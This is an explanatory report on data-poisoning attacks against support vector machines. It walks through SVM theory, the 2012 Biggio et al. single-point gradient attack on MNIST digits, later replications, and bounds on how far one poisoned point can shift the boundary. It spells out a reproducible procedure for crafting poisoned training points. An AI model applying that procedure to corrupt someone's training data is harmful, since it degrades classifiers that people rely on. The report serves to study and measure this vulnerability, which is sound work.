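# How a single poisoned training point can raise the error of a support vector machine, and which classifiers resist it

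## What are a margin-based classifier, a support vector and a poisoned point?

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the examples a machine-learning system learns from. A support vector machine (SVM) sorts inputs into two classes, such as images of a 7 and images of a 1, by drawing a boundary between them. Only the training examples close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine its position. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) added one crafted example to the training data of small SVMs for handwritten digits, which raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

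### The linear classifier and its margin

An input x is a list of numbers. For a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels the list has 784 entries, one brightness value per pixel. Each training point pairs an input x_i with a label y_i, which is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier multiplies every entry of x by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

f(x) = w·x + b

The classifier predicts +1 when the score f(x) is zero or more and −1 when it is negative. The boundary is the set of inputs with f(x) = 0, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The vector w determines which way the boundary faces, and b shifts it.

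The product y·f(x) is positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it does not. The distance of a point from the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. In the literature, "margin" can mean either the distance from the boundary to the nearest training points or the signed score y·f(x) of a single point.

If some line separates two clusters of points, usually many lines do. The hard-margin SVM picks the one whose nearest training points are as far away as possible, because a wide margin generally means fewer errors on new data. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it was, so the scale is free, and the convention is to give the nearest points a score of exactly 1 in absolute value. Their distance is then 1/‖w‖, and making the margin wide means making w short:

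minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point

This problem has no solution when the classes overlap. One mislabelled point deep inside the opposite cluster leaves no linear boundary that separates the classes. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to such data, and "SVM" now usually refers to their version.

### The soft margin, C and λ

The soft-margin SVM lets points violate the margin and charges for each violation:

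minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i))

The term max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) is the hinge loss. It is 0 for a point with a signed score of 1.5, 0.6 for a score of 0.4, and 10 for a score of −9. As the score falls below 1, the loss grows linearly and without limit.

*Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) explains that minimising the number of misclassified points is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, and that even approximate solutions are hard to find. The hinge loss is never smaller than the number of errors, and it is convex, so any local minimum of the objective is also a global minimum, and standard solvers can reach it. Its drawback, which matters for poisoning, is that a misplaced point's loss grows with its distance from where it ought to be, whereas the point would add only 1 to a count of errors however misplaced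 it was.

C is the price of training errors. With a small C the solution keeps a wide margin and accepts many violations. With a large C it gives up width to reduce them, and on separable data a large enough C brings back the hard-margin SVM. Many papers average the loss over the n training points instead and put the adjustable constant on the other term:

minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i))

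Dividing this by λ gives the earlier form with C = 1/(λn), so the two forms have the same solution. If λ stays fixed, C shrinks as the training set grows. With λ = 0.01, C is 0.1 for 1,000 points and 0.01 for 10,000. A practitioner who fixes C instead keeps the weight on each point's loss the same at any size. The meaning of C can also vary within a paper. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) first writes the general learning problem with C times the average loss and then the SVM with C times the sum, and those two constants differ by a factor of n.

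### Support vectors

A second way of writing the same problem, its dual, shows how much each training point contributes to the boundary. The derivation that Hofmann and colleagues give starts by replacing each hinge loss with a "slack" variable ξ_i, which must satisfy ξ_i ≥ 0 and y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 − ξ_i. It then attaches a multiplier α_i ≥ 0 to the margin constraint and another, η_i ≥ 0, to the constraint ξ_i ≥ 0. At the minimum the derivatives with respect to w, b and ξ_i vanish, which yields three conditions:

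- w = Σ α_i y_i x_i
- Σ α_i y_i = 0
- α_i + η_i = C, and therefore 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C

The vector w is a weighted sum of the training points, and α_i is the weight of point i. The weights of the positive points have the same total as those of the negative points, and no weight can exceed C. The solver finds the weights by minimising ½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j (x_i·x_j) − Σ_i α_i within these limits.

A multiplier can differ from zero only if its constraint holds with equality. That rule divides the training set into three groups, for which the 2012 paper by Biggio and colleagues supplies the names:

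- Reserve points have y·f(x) > 1 and α = 0. The classifier gets them right with room to spare, and they add nothing to w.
- Margin support vectors have y·f(x) = 1 and α between 0 and C.
- Error support vectors have y·f(x) < 1 and α = C. They lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary.

In exceptional cases, a point exactly on the margin has a weight of 0 or C. This report calls any point with non-zero weight a support vector, although one passage of *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) uses the term only for points exactly on the margin.

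This example illustrates the groups with three positive points on a number line, at 3, 1 and 0.2, and three negative points, at −3, −1 and 0.4. The negative point at 0.4 lies among the positives. With C = 1, the soft-margin SVM has the solution w = 1 and b = 0, so f(x) = x. The boundary is at 0 and the edges of the margin are at −1 and 1.

| Position x | Label y | y·f(x) | Hinge loss | Weight α | Kind of point |
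|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | reserve point |
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | margin support vector |
| 0.2 | +1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | error support vector (inside the margin) |
| 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 1 | error support vector (misclassified) |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | margin support vector |
| −3 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | reserve point |

The weights satisfy the conditions, since the weighted sum is 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, which is w, and each class has a total weight of 1.6. Moving the positive point from 3 to 300, or deleting it, does not change the boundary. But the misclassified point at 0.4 has the largest weight that C permits. The objective does not distinguish a wrong label from a rare but genuine case, and either one gets full weight.

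### Kernels

The dual problem involves the inputs only through the dot products x_i·x_j, so a kernel can replace them. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that equals the dot product of the inputs after some mapping into another space, the feature space. The score becomes f(x) = Σ α_i y_i k(x_i, x) + b, which can be calculated without computing the mapping. The linear kernel is the plain dot product, k(x, x′) = x·x′. The Gaussian or RBF (radial basis function) kernel is k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that σ controls. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions, and a flat boundary there can be a closed curve around a cluster in the original space. Every point has length 1 in this feature space because k(x, x) = 1, whereas under the linear kernel only the data format limits a point's length.

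### Other margin-based learners

The SVM is one of a family of methods whose training loss depends on each point only through its signed score, m = y·f(x). *Boosting Algorithms* (Bühlmann and Hothorn, 2007) compares several such losses as functions of m. The table gives the values of four of them for a point classified correctly by a wide margin (m = 2), a point on the boundary (m = 0) and a point that is badly misclassified (m = −3).

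| Learner | Loss | m = 2 | m = 0 | m = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Logistic regression | ln(1 + e^−m) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 3.05 |
| AdaBoost | e^−m | 0.14 | 1 | 20.1 |
| Perceptron | max(0, −m) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The steepness of the loss at a point's score determines how much that point influences the boundary. For the hinge loss, the steepness is either 0 or 1, which produces the weights of 0 and C. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model for the probability of a class, has a smooth loss whose steepness is always between 0 and 1 and never reaches either. Every training point therefore has some influence, so there are no reserve points, though well-classified points have little.

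Boosting combines the votes of many simple classifiers. AdaBoost, the best-known version, raises the weight of misclassified examples after each round, and Bühlmann and Hothorn show that this essentially amounts to minimising the exponential loss. This loss puts no limit on the influence of a bad point. Buzas (2023) shows in *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* that minimising it is the same as minimising the sum of squared standardised residuals of a logistic regression. If the model assigns probability p to a point's recorded label, the squared residual is (1 − p)/p. A point whose label has a probability of 1% contributes 99, compared with 4.6 under the logistic loss.

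The perceptron, which is older than the SVM, goes through the examples one at a time and adds y·x to w whenever it misclassifies one. Its loss is the hinge loss without the margin requirement, so it accepts any boundary that separates the training data, however close that boundary passes to the points.

### What a poisoning adversary may do

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training set by inserting or modifying examples. Evasion attacks happen after training, when the adversary disguises an input to the classifier. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

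Inserting new points is often the easiest way to poison training data. An attacker can rarely edit a company's database, but security firms collect malware from public repositories and decoy machines, and anybody can send malware there. Altering existing points takes more access. A label flip changes only the label of an existing point. Xiao and colleagues describe how an attacker with an ordinary account could flip labels in a collaborative spam filter by marking messages wrongly. They limit the attacker to at most L flips. Finding the most damaging set of flips is hard because there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 labels out of 100, and testing each choice means training another SVM. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls only the inputs, and somebody else assigns the labels, for instance by using antivirus software.

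Analysts also restrict the adversary to a feasible set, the points it can insert. For images, this may be all pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones, so one poisoned point among 100 clean ones is a rate of 1%.

Attacks also differ in their aim. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes three kinds. Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to raise the error on ordinary test data. Targeted poisoning is meant to change the predictions on particular test inputs, such as one file, while the rest stay correct. A backdoor attack makes the classifier learn a hidden association between a chosen pattern, the trigger, and a chosen class. The classifier works normally until an input carries the trigger, so the attacker has to tamper with test inputs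 as well as training data. The 2012 attack on SVMs was indiscriminate and worked by insertion.

### What the adversary knows

In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues list five things an adversary might know: the training data, the features that represent each input, the learning algorithm, the parameters of the trained classifier, and the classifier's responses to queries. For their poisoning attack, they assume the adversary knows the first four. Anyone who has the data and the algorithm can get the parameters by training the same SVM. Such full knowledge is usually called "white-box".

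Real attackers rarely know this much, as the researchers who make the assumption acknowledge. They make it because a defence that works only while the attacker is ignorant fails once the secret leaks, and because attackers can often easily make up for what they don't know. For example, an attacker who cannot see the training data of a network-intrusion detector can record similar traffic, train a substitute classifier on it and craft the poisoned points against that substitute. Cinà and colleagues report that attacks built this way often also work against the real target.

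The meaning of "perfect knowledge" varies between papers. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), it includes the test data, which a real attacker would rarely have. The attacker in the 2012 paper knows the training set but not the test set, and estimates the damage on separate examples drawn from the same source.

An adversary with full knowledge may still not find the most harmful point. The search for it is not a convex problem, and the method in both papers climbs step by step to a local peak, which may not be the highest. The experiments therefore give lower bounds on the error rate a fully informed adversary could cause, although the 2014 chapter presents the assumption of full knowledge as a way to compute the highest error rate that poisoning can cause.

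## What did the one-point experiment show?

In 2012, Biggio and colleagues looked for the single training example that would harm an SVM most. Until then, researchers had studied poisoning only against simple anomaly detectors. Ten years later, the paper won the International Conference on Machine Learning's Test of Time Award. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the committee considered it one of the earliest and most influential papers on poisoning.

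### How the attack finds its point

The adversary first fixes the label of the new point, for example "1" in the task of telling 7s from 1s. In the paper, the class with this label is the attacking class and the other is the attacked class. The adversary then chooses the point's position, x_c. To test a position, the adversary can add the point to the training set, train the SVM and total the hinge loss on a separate set of validation examples. The most harmful position is the one with the highest total. A computer can try a fine grid of positions in two dimensions but not in 784, one for each pixel, so the adversary needs to know which direction to move the point. The adversary uses the hinge loss to find this direction because it changes gradually as the point moves, while the number of validation errors changes only in jumps.

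The direction comes from a property of the SVM that Cauwenberghs and Poggio used in 2001 to update a trained SVM one example at a time. If x_c moves a tiny distance, the new solution must still meet the conditions for a minimum, so every margin support vector must keep a signed score of exactly 1, and the weights of the two classes must still balance. Error support vectors stay at weight C and reserve points at 0, so only the weights of the margin support vectors and the constant b can adjust, and they do so smoothly. This holds as long as no point changes group. If a reserve point reaches the margin, for instance, the groups change and the adversary has to recalculate the response.

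In a small example with C = 1, the training set has positive points at (1, 0) and (0, 0), a negative point at (−1, 0), and a poisoned point with a negative label at (0.5, q). At q = 0.5, the points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are margin support vectors with weight 0.75, the other two are error support vectors with weight 1, and the classifier is f(x) = x₁ − 0.5x₂. The general solution is f(x) = x₁ − q·x₂, so raising the poisoned point tilts the boundary. Raising it to q = 1 lowers the score of a positive validation example at (1, 1) from 0.5 to 0 and doubles its hinge loss from 0.5 to 1. Moving the poisoned point sideways from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.5) doesn't change the classifier, because the weights of the two margin support vectors rise to 0.8 and cancel the shift. The general solution holds until q ≈ 1.22, where the poisoned point reaches the edge of the margin. If the point moves any higher,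 its weight starts to fall.

In general, the gradient of the validation loss L is

∂L/∂x_c = −α_c Σ_k ( ∂Q_kc/∂x_c + M_k ∂Q_sc/∂x_c )

The sum runs over the validation examples k with positive loss. Q_kc is the kernel value k(x_k, x_c) multiplied by the two labels, and Q_sc contains the same products for the margin support vectors. The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of the poisoned point on the score of example k. The second term is the compensation by the margin support vectors, with coefficients M_k that the adversary calculates from those vectors and example k. Both the 2012 paper and the 2014 chapter print the formula without the minus sign, but it is needed because the loss rises when the score falls.

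The method depends on the poisoned point's position only through the derivatives of the kernel, so it works for any differentiable kernel. It also produces an actual input, such as an image. Earlier attacks on kernel methods constructed points in the feature space, which an attacker has no practical way to turn into data.

The weight of the poisoned point, α_c, multiplies the whole gradient expression. Once the point becomes a reserve point, α_c is 0, so the gradient is also 0 and the search stops. The attack code in the Python library SecML therefore returns a gradient of zero whenever α_c is zero.

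The full procedure has four steps:

1. Copy an example of the attacked class and give the copy the wrong label. Such a point usually starts deep on the wrong side of the boundary, which makes it an error support vector.
2. Train the SVM with this point included.
3. Compute the gradient and move the point a small, fixed distance in the direction in which the validation loss rises fastest. If the point leaves the feasible set, put it back on the edge.
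4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising noticeably.

The steps are small because a long one might cause some point to change groups, which would make the gradient invalid. Biggio and colleagues call the method "arguably a crude algorithmic procedure".

### Two clouds of points

The first test used artificial two-dimensional data, which let the researchers check the search against the whole range of positions. They drew 25 training points and 500 validation points per class from two round Gaussian clouds centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with a variance of 0.6 in each direction. The clouds overlap slightly, so even the best possible line misclassifies about 2.6% of new points. They then trained a separate SVM with C = 1 for each position of a poisoned point in a square from −5 to 5, and mapped the resulting loss and error.

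With the linear kernel, the loss kept rising as the point moved outwards, so the researchers confined the point to a square from −4 to 4. The search ended in a corner of the square, so the square's size determined where the point ended up and how far it could pull the boundary. With an RBF kernel, the search stopped at a peak inside the square, which was also the position with the highest classification error. The maps show that the hinge loss is a good stand-in for the error. They also confirm that the loss surface has several peaks, so the result depends on where the search starts.

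### The handwritten digits

The second test used MNIST, a public collection of images of handwritten digits. The three tasks were to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. For each task, the researchers drew 100 training images and 500 validation images at random and trained a linear SVM with C = 1 on the 784 pixel values. They measured the final error on all of MNIST's test images of the two digits. The paper reports about 2,000 test images per digit, but that is closer to the total for a pair, since 1 and 7 together have 2,163.

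One poisoned point raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. On 2,163 test images, that would be an increase from roughly 40–110 mistakes to 320–430.

The finished images look like badly written digits. The lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened during the search until it resembled a 1. The bottom of a 9 became rounder, like that of an 8, and the 4 gained a ring of noise that suggested a 0. A person checking the training set might well accept such an image with its false label, although nobody tested this.

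Each search starts with an ordinary image that has the wrong label, so the error before the first step is the effect of a single random label error. The mislabelled image is a copy added to the training set, not an existing point whose label was flipped. The paper plots this initial error but does not state its value. In all three tasks it was clearly lower than the error at the end of the search. The optimised position therefore accounts for a large part of the damage, and a random labelling mistake would not normally do as much.

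The error was generally higher on the validation images than on the test images. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the smaller size of the validation set. The search probably contributes too, because it picks the point that does the most harm on those 500 validation images. The 15–20% figure avoids this problem because it comes from test images that the search did not use.

### The best run and the average run

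The 2012 paper describes the single-point results as "exemplary runs". In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues explain that they obtained these results by running the search five times from different starting images and keeping the best result.

Both publications also report an experiment in which the adversary inserts several points, one after another, all with the same label. The researchers averaged the error over repeated random draws of 100 training and 500 validation images and did not restart the search. The error rose steadily with the number of poisoned points. According to the chapter, the adversary had to poison at least 4–6% of the training data, or about four to six points, to reach an error of 15–20%. The best run of the one-point experiment reached that error with a single point. If every poisoned point had contributed equally, each would have added about two to four percentage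 points to the error.

The chapter attributes this gap to the restarts. Another possible reason is that the single-point figures come from one displayed run per pair of digits, whereas the others are averages over many training sets. Some random samples of 100 images probably leave an SVM more exposed than others. The researchers found that the error varied a great deal between runs, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets. They did not publish the distribution of the damage from a single point, so it is impossible to say how unusual a rise to 15–20% was.

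Keeping the best of five runs is a reasonable way to measure what a determined attacker could achieve, because an attacker who has the training data can also restart the search, compare the results on validation images and insert only the most harmful point. But the best of five is a poor estimate of how much harm a single run usually does, and a worse estimate of the harm from a training example that is bad by accident. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) nevertheless presents the result as proof of the "high vulnerability" of SVMs in general.

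Four to six points could probably also do more damage than the multi-point result shows. Mei and Zhu (2015) point out in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* that the 2012 method is greedy, meaning it optimises one point at a time. Biggio and colleagues had themselves suggested moving all the points together as an improvement.

### What the adversary controlled

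All these figures are for an adversary who knows all the training data. They do not apply to attacks built on substitute data, which the 2014 chapter leaves to future work.

The adversary also chose the label, which the researchers describe as an important practical limitation. In a clean-label attack, an honest person would label the poisoned point, so the adversary would need a harmful point that this person is likely to mislabel. The blurred digits suggest that such points may exist, but the researchers did not search for them.

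Digits are also convenient for the attacker because any list of 784 permitted pixel values is an image. A spam filter or malware detector calculates its features from a message or file, often by steps that are hard to reverse, so an attacker may know the ideal feature values and still be unable to create a message or file that has them.

### Repeats on larger training sets

Researchers later ran the attack on larger training sets, but with many poisoned points. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues used 400 training images, 1,000 validation images and 1,000 test images for the tasks 9 v 8 and 4 v 0, and averaged five runs (*The Hammer and the Nut*, 2021). The error again grew steadily with the share of poisoned points. The SVM was less robust with C = 100 than with C = 1, which fits the fact that C is the largest weight one point can receive.

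The same study tested a much simpler attack, which finds an image typical of one class and gives it the label of the other. This method needs no access to the training set and never retrains the SVM. It did about as much damage as the 2012 method, and sometimes more when C was 100. It took 11 seconds to produce 100 points for 4 v 0 with C = 1, while the 2012 method took 123 seconds. An adversary who can insert many points therefore needs neither the gradient nor full knowledge of the training data to attack a linear SVM. This may not hold for an adversary with only one point, because the 2012 comparison with random label errors suggests that careful placement matters more in that case.

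The attack had a much weaker effect on a far larger training set. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya and colleagues (2020) attacked a linear SVM trained on all 13,007 MNIST training images of 1 and 7. The attack they describe is the gradient attack of 2012, although their results table cites a 2011 paper by Biggio and colleagues on label noise. The clean SVM had a test error of 1.1%. Poisoning raised the error to 1.3% at a rate of 5% (about 650 points), 1.8% at 15% and 3.2% at 30%.

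This was not a clean test of how the effect changes with the size of the training set. The search was so slow that Suya and colleagues inserted each point 100 times, so the 650 points at the 5% rate were copies of only about seven images. Even then, the computation took three days. Their SVM also averages the loss over the training set, which for a given λ makes C smaller as the set grows. The weak result was partly due to the attack method, since their own newer method raised the error to 3.8% at the 5% rate and to 15.7% at 30%. Still, the older method could not match with thousands of points among 13,007 what it had achieved with one point among 100 in the best run of 2012. The effect also depends on the data. Using full data sets, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, seriously harmed a spam filter with 1% poisoned data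 but hardly affected a classifier of 1s and 7s.

One software tutorial, *Poisoning Attack against SVM*, does report a large effect from a single point in a bigger training set. Accuracy dropped sharply from 95.6% after one crafted image was added to 6,000 training images. However, the tutorial measured accuracy on the same validation images that had guided the search for the crafted image, which inflates the apparent damage. A single demonstration is also weak evidence.

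The closest experiments from 2026 also insert or alter more than one point. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, attacked logistic regression on eight data sets. They kept the best of five starts, as in the 2014 chapter, but averaged the results over five random splits of the data. A poisoning rate of 5% reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 26 percentage points. The largest drop was on a spam data set, with about 69 poisoned points among 1,380. The smallest training set, about 64 measurements of glass fragments, received only three poisoned points, and accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Evidently, a few poisoned points do not necessarily do much damage even when the training set is small. Costa and colleagues suggest reasons for the differences between data sets but did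 not test them.

Random errors do much less harm than crafted points, as the 2012 comparison would suggest. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained a linear SVM to recognise all ten digits from 8,000 MNIST images. When they changed 400 of the labels at random, its accuracy fell from 84% to 81.25%. One optimised point caused a larger loss in the best runs on 100 images, although ten-class and two-class tasks are not directly comparable.

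The 2012 experiment shows that a single poisoned point can multiply the error of a linear SVM several times over when the adversary knows the training set of 100 images, chooses the point's label and can restart the search. It does not show that one point usually has this effect, even at that size, and the averages in the 2014 chapter suggest that it does not. To find out how often it happens, researchers would have to insert a single optimised point into many random training sets of different sizes, keep C the same, and publish all the results instead of only the best ones.

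## How can one point move the boundary so far?

At the SVM solution, w = Σ α_i y_i x_i. Each training point therefore pulls w in the direction y_i x_i with a force of α_i‖x_i‖, while the penalty ½‖w‖² pulls w back towards zero with a force of ‖w‖. Training ends where these forces cancel. A poisoned point adds another force, and how far the boundary moves depends on how strong that force is and what resists it.

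### The pull of a misclassified point

The hinge loss has the same slope at every score below 1, so a misclassified point with weight C pulls with a force of C‖x‖ whether its score is −1 or −1,000. An adversary therefore needs a longer x to get more force from one point. Suppose C = 1 and there are 100 clean points, 50 at (1, 0) with the label +1 and 50 at (−1, 0) with the label −1. Each clean point pulls w to the right along the first axis with a force of at most 1, for a total of at most 100. One point at (−101, 0) with the label +1 pulls w to the left with a force of up to 101, which is enough to overcome the clean points. An SVM without a bias term ends up with w = (−1/101, 0), which misclassifies every clean point. An SVM with a bias term ends up with w = 0 and b = 1, so it classifies every input as positive and misclassifies half of the clean points.

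This is why Biggio and colleagues had to confine the poisoned point to a square when they attacked a linear SVM in the two-cloud experiment. For images, the permitted pixel values set the limit.

If the SVM has a bias term, the solution must also satisfy Σ α_i y_i = 0. When a poisoned point has the label +1 and weight C, the solver must therefore put C more weight on negative clean points, C less on positive ones, or some mixture of the two. The poisoned point contributes C·x_c to w, and these changes contribute roughly −C times a weighted average of the clean points' positions. The effect on w therefore depends on how far x_c lies from the clean points, not from the origin. Distance from the origin can't matter, because adding the same vector to every input leaves w unchanged when the bias is free.

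### A limit on how far w can move

Without a free bias, one added point x_c can move the weight vector w by at most C‖x_c‖. To prove this, let G(w) be the clean objective, ½‖w‖² plus C times the total hinge loss of the clean points, and let w₀ be its minimiser. Let h(w) be the hinge loss of the poisoned point. The poisoned SVM minimises G(w) + C·h(w). Let w₁ be the minimiser of this sum, and let d = ‖w₁ − w₀‖.

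Both objectives contain the term ½‖w‖², which makes them strongly convex: at a distance d from its minimum, each is at least ½d² above its lowest value. Therefore:

1. G(w₁) ≥ G(w₀) + ½d²
2. G(w₀) + C·h(w₀) ≥ G(w₁) + C·h(w₁) + ½d²
3. Adding the two gives d² ≤ C·(h(w₀) − h(w₁)) ≤ C‖x_c‖d

The last step holds because the hinge loss changes no faster than the score, and the score of x_c changes by at most ‖x_c‖d. Dividing by d gives

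‖w₁ − w₀‖ ≤ C‖x_c‖ = ‖x_c‖/(λn)

The third line also implies a second limit. Since h(w₁) cannot be negative, d is at most √(C·h(w₀)), where h(w₀) is the poisoned point's loss under the clean classifier. This limit is often the tighter of the two when the point's feature vector is long.

A limit on w becomes a limit on predictions in one more step. The score of a test input x changes by at most ‖w₁ − w₀‖·‖x‖, so its predicted class can change only if

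|w₀·x| ≤ C‖x_c‖‖x‖

The error rate can rise by at most the share of test inputs that satisfy this condition. No single added point of that length, whatever its position or label, can change the predictions for test inputs further from the boundary.

The first limit fails when the bias is free, because b can also change and the objective doesn't penalise it. In the example with the point at (−101, 0), b jumped from 0 to 1. The second limit still holds for w but doesn't restrict b. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues avoid the problem by appending a constant entry of 1 to each input and treating its weight as the bias. This adds b² to the penalty, so it isn't strictly equivalent to the original formulation, although they call it equivalent. The proof then works as before, with √(‖x_c‖² + 1) in place of ‖x_c‖.

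### A turn of 45 degrees

The clean points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) also show what a nearby poisoned point can do. Suppose there are n of them, half in each class. The clean SVM has w = (1, 0), and its boundary is the vertical axis. The adversary adds one point at (0, r), labeled +1. It lies on the boundary, so its hinge loss starts at 1.

No clean point has anything in its second coordinate. The SVM can therefore choose the second entry of w, here called v, without changing the score of any clean point, and it picks the v that minimises

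½v² + C·max(0, 1 − rv)

The poisoned point pulls v upwards with a force of Cr and the penalty pulls it down with a force of v, so v settles at Cr. The exception is when the poisoned point reaches the edge of the margin first, which happens at v = 1/r. After that it has no loss left to reduce. The solution is

w = (1, min(Cr, 1/r))

A point with small r has little effect on w, and one with large r needs only a slight tilt to reach a score of 1. The tilt is greatest at r = 1/√C, where the two expressions are equal and v = √C. This equals the second limit above for a point whose loss starts at 1. For any r up to 1/√C, w moves by exactly Cr, which is the first limit. So neither limit can be improved without assuming more about the data.

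A free bias makes no difference here as long as C is at most 1. The solver balances the poisoned point by shifting weight from the positive clean points to the negative ones, but y_i x_i is (1, 0) for both groups, so the shift doesn't change w.

To see how the tilt affects the error, suppose that test inputs lie at (1, z) and (−1, z), where z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The clean classifier ignores z and makes no mistakes. The poisoned classifier gives a positive input the score 1 + vz, so it misclassifies the input whenever z is below −1/v. The table shows the adversary's best choice of r for three training sets, all with λ = 0.01.

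| Clean points n | C = 1/(λn) | Best r | Tilt v | Turn of the boundary | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 45° | 15.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 17.5° | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 5.7° | practically zero (about 10⁻²³) |

The 15.9% falls within the range that the 2012 experiment found on digits, but only by coincidence. The drop in error from one row to the next matters more. The angle shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, but the error falls much faster because inputs from a normal distribution become rare very quickly away from the centre. With a distribution that produces more extreme values, the error would fall more slowly.

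The improvement comes from C, not from the number of points itself. If C stayed at 1, the boundary would turn by 45° with 10,000 clean points, just as it does with 100. v has no effect on the loss at any clean point, so adding more of them doesn't make the boundary harder to turn.

The training error does not show the damage either. With w = (1, 1), every clean training point still has a score of exactly 1 and a hinge loss of zero, as does the poisoned point. The damage appears only on inputs that differ from the training data in the second coordinate.

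The position (0, r) keeps the algebra simple, but an adversary who can place the point more freely could do more damage. With C = 1 and n = 100 again, a poisoned point at (−8, 3), well behind the negative cluster, with the label +1 has a score of −8 and a loss of 9 under the clean classifier. Adding it changes the solution to w = (1, 3), which turns the boundary by about 72° and raises the test error to 37%. The point pulls harder on v because its second coordinate is 3, and it keeps pulling for longer because the tilt has to make up for a score of −8. The change in w has length 3, which exactly matches the second limit, √(1 × 9) = 3, and is well below the limit C‖x_c‖, which is about 8.5.

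### Without a cap on the weights

The hard-margin SVM corresponds to an infinite C, so its weights α have no upper limit and the formula for the example becomes v = 1/r for every r. Points close to the boundary then do the most harm. A point at (0, 0.01) labeled +1 gives v = 100 and a test error of 49.6%, almost the same as guessing.

A hard-margin SVM with a free bias could avoid the effect of this point by shifting the boundary sideways, but that would not work for a poisoned point at (−1, r), right beside the negative cluster. The classifier has to give that point a score of at least 1 and its clean neighbours a score of −1 or less, so v must be at least 2/r. In general, two training points with opposite labels at a distance D force ‖w‖ to be at least 2/D, however many other points there are. If the poisoned point coincides with a clean point of the other class, the problem has no solution.

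A large finite C behaves similarly over most of the range. With C = 100, the boundary in the bias-free example tilts most at v = 10, where it turns by 84°. Cinà and colleagues compared C = 100 with C = 1 in attack experiments on digits and found a smaller difference in the same direction.

### Directions that the training data leave open

The example works because the test inputs vary in a direction in which the clean training points do not. Adding variation in that direction to the training points greatly weakens the attack. Suppose the 100 clean points are spread evenly over the four corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with the class still given by the first coordinate and C = 1. The size of the training set, C and the clean error rate are the same as before, but any tilt v now lowers the scores of half of the clean points, so the first entry of w must grow to 1 + v to keep them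 outside the margin. The adversary's best point on the vertical axis is now at r = 2, which produces w = (1.5, 0.5), a turn of 18°, and a test error of 0.13% instead of 15.9%.

A training set of 100 images with 784 pixels each spans at most 100 dimensions, which leaves at least 684 directions at right angles to every image. The clean w is a weighted sum of the training images, so it has no component in any of these directions. A poisoned image usually has a component in some of them, and it adds α_c times that component to w. The clean images have no component there to cancel this contribution, so only the penalty ½‖w‖² limits it.

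Many of these open directions are harmless. For example, pixels at the edge of the frame are black in nearly all handwritten digits, and a weight on a pixel that is always zero doesn't affect any score. The adversary needs directions that are missing from the training images but present in the test images. There should be many of these, because new handwriting always differs a little from any 100 samples.

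If 101 images are linearly independent, a flat boundary can separate them under any assignment of labels, including a false one. If C is large enough, the SVM can then fit the poisoned image's label and still classify every clean training image correctly. This is usually possible with 100 images in 784 dimensions, but in two dimensions a mislabelled point deep inside the opposite cluster stays misclassified, because a line that fitted its label would misclassify too many of its neighbours.

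### What the limit permits for the digits

In the digit experiments, C was 1 and pixel values lay between 0 and 1. The longest possible image is completely white and has a length of √784 = 28, while a typical MNIST image is mostly black and has a length of about 9. For an SVM without a free bias, the limit therefore allows one poisoned image to change the score of a typical test image by up to 28 × 9 = 252. Training images on the edge of the margin have a score of 1, so a test image would have to lie about 250 times as far from the boundary as they do to be safe.

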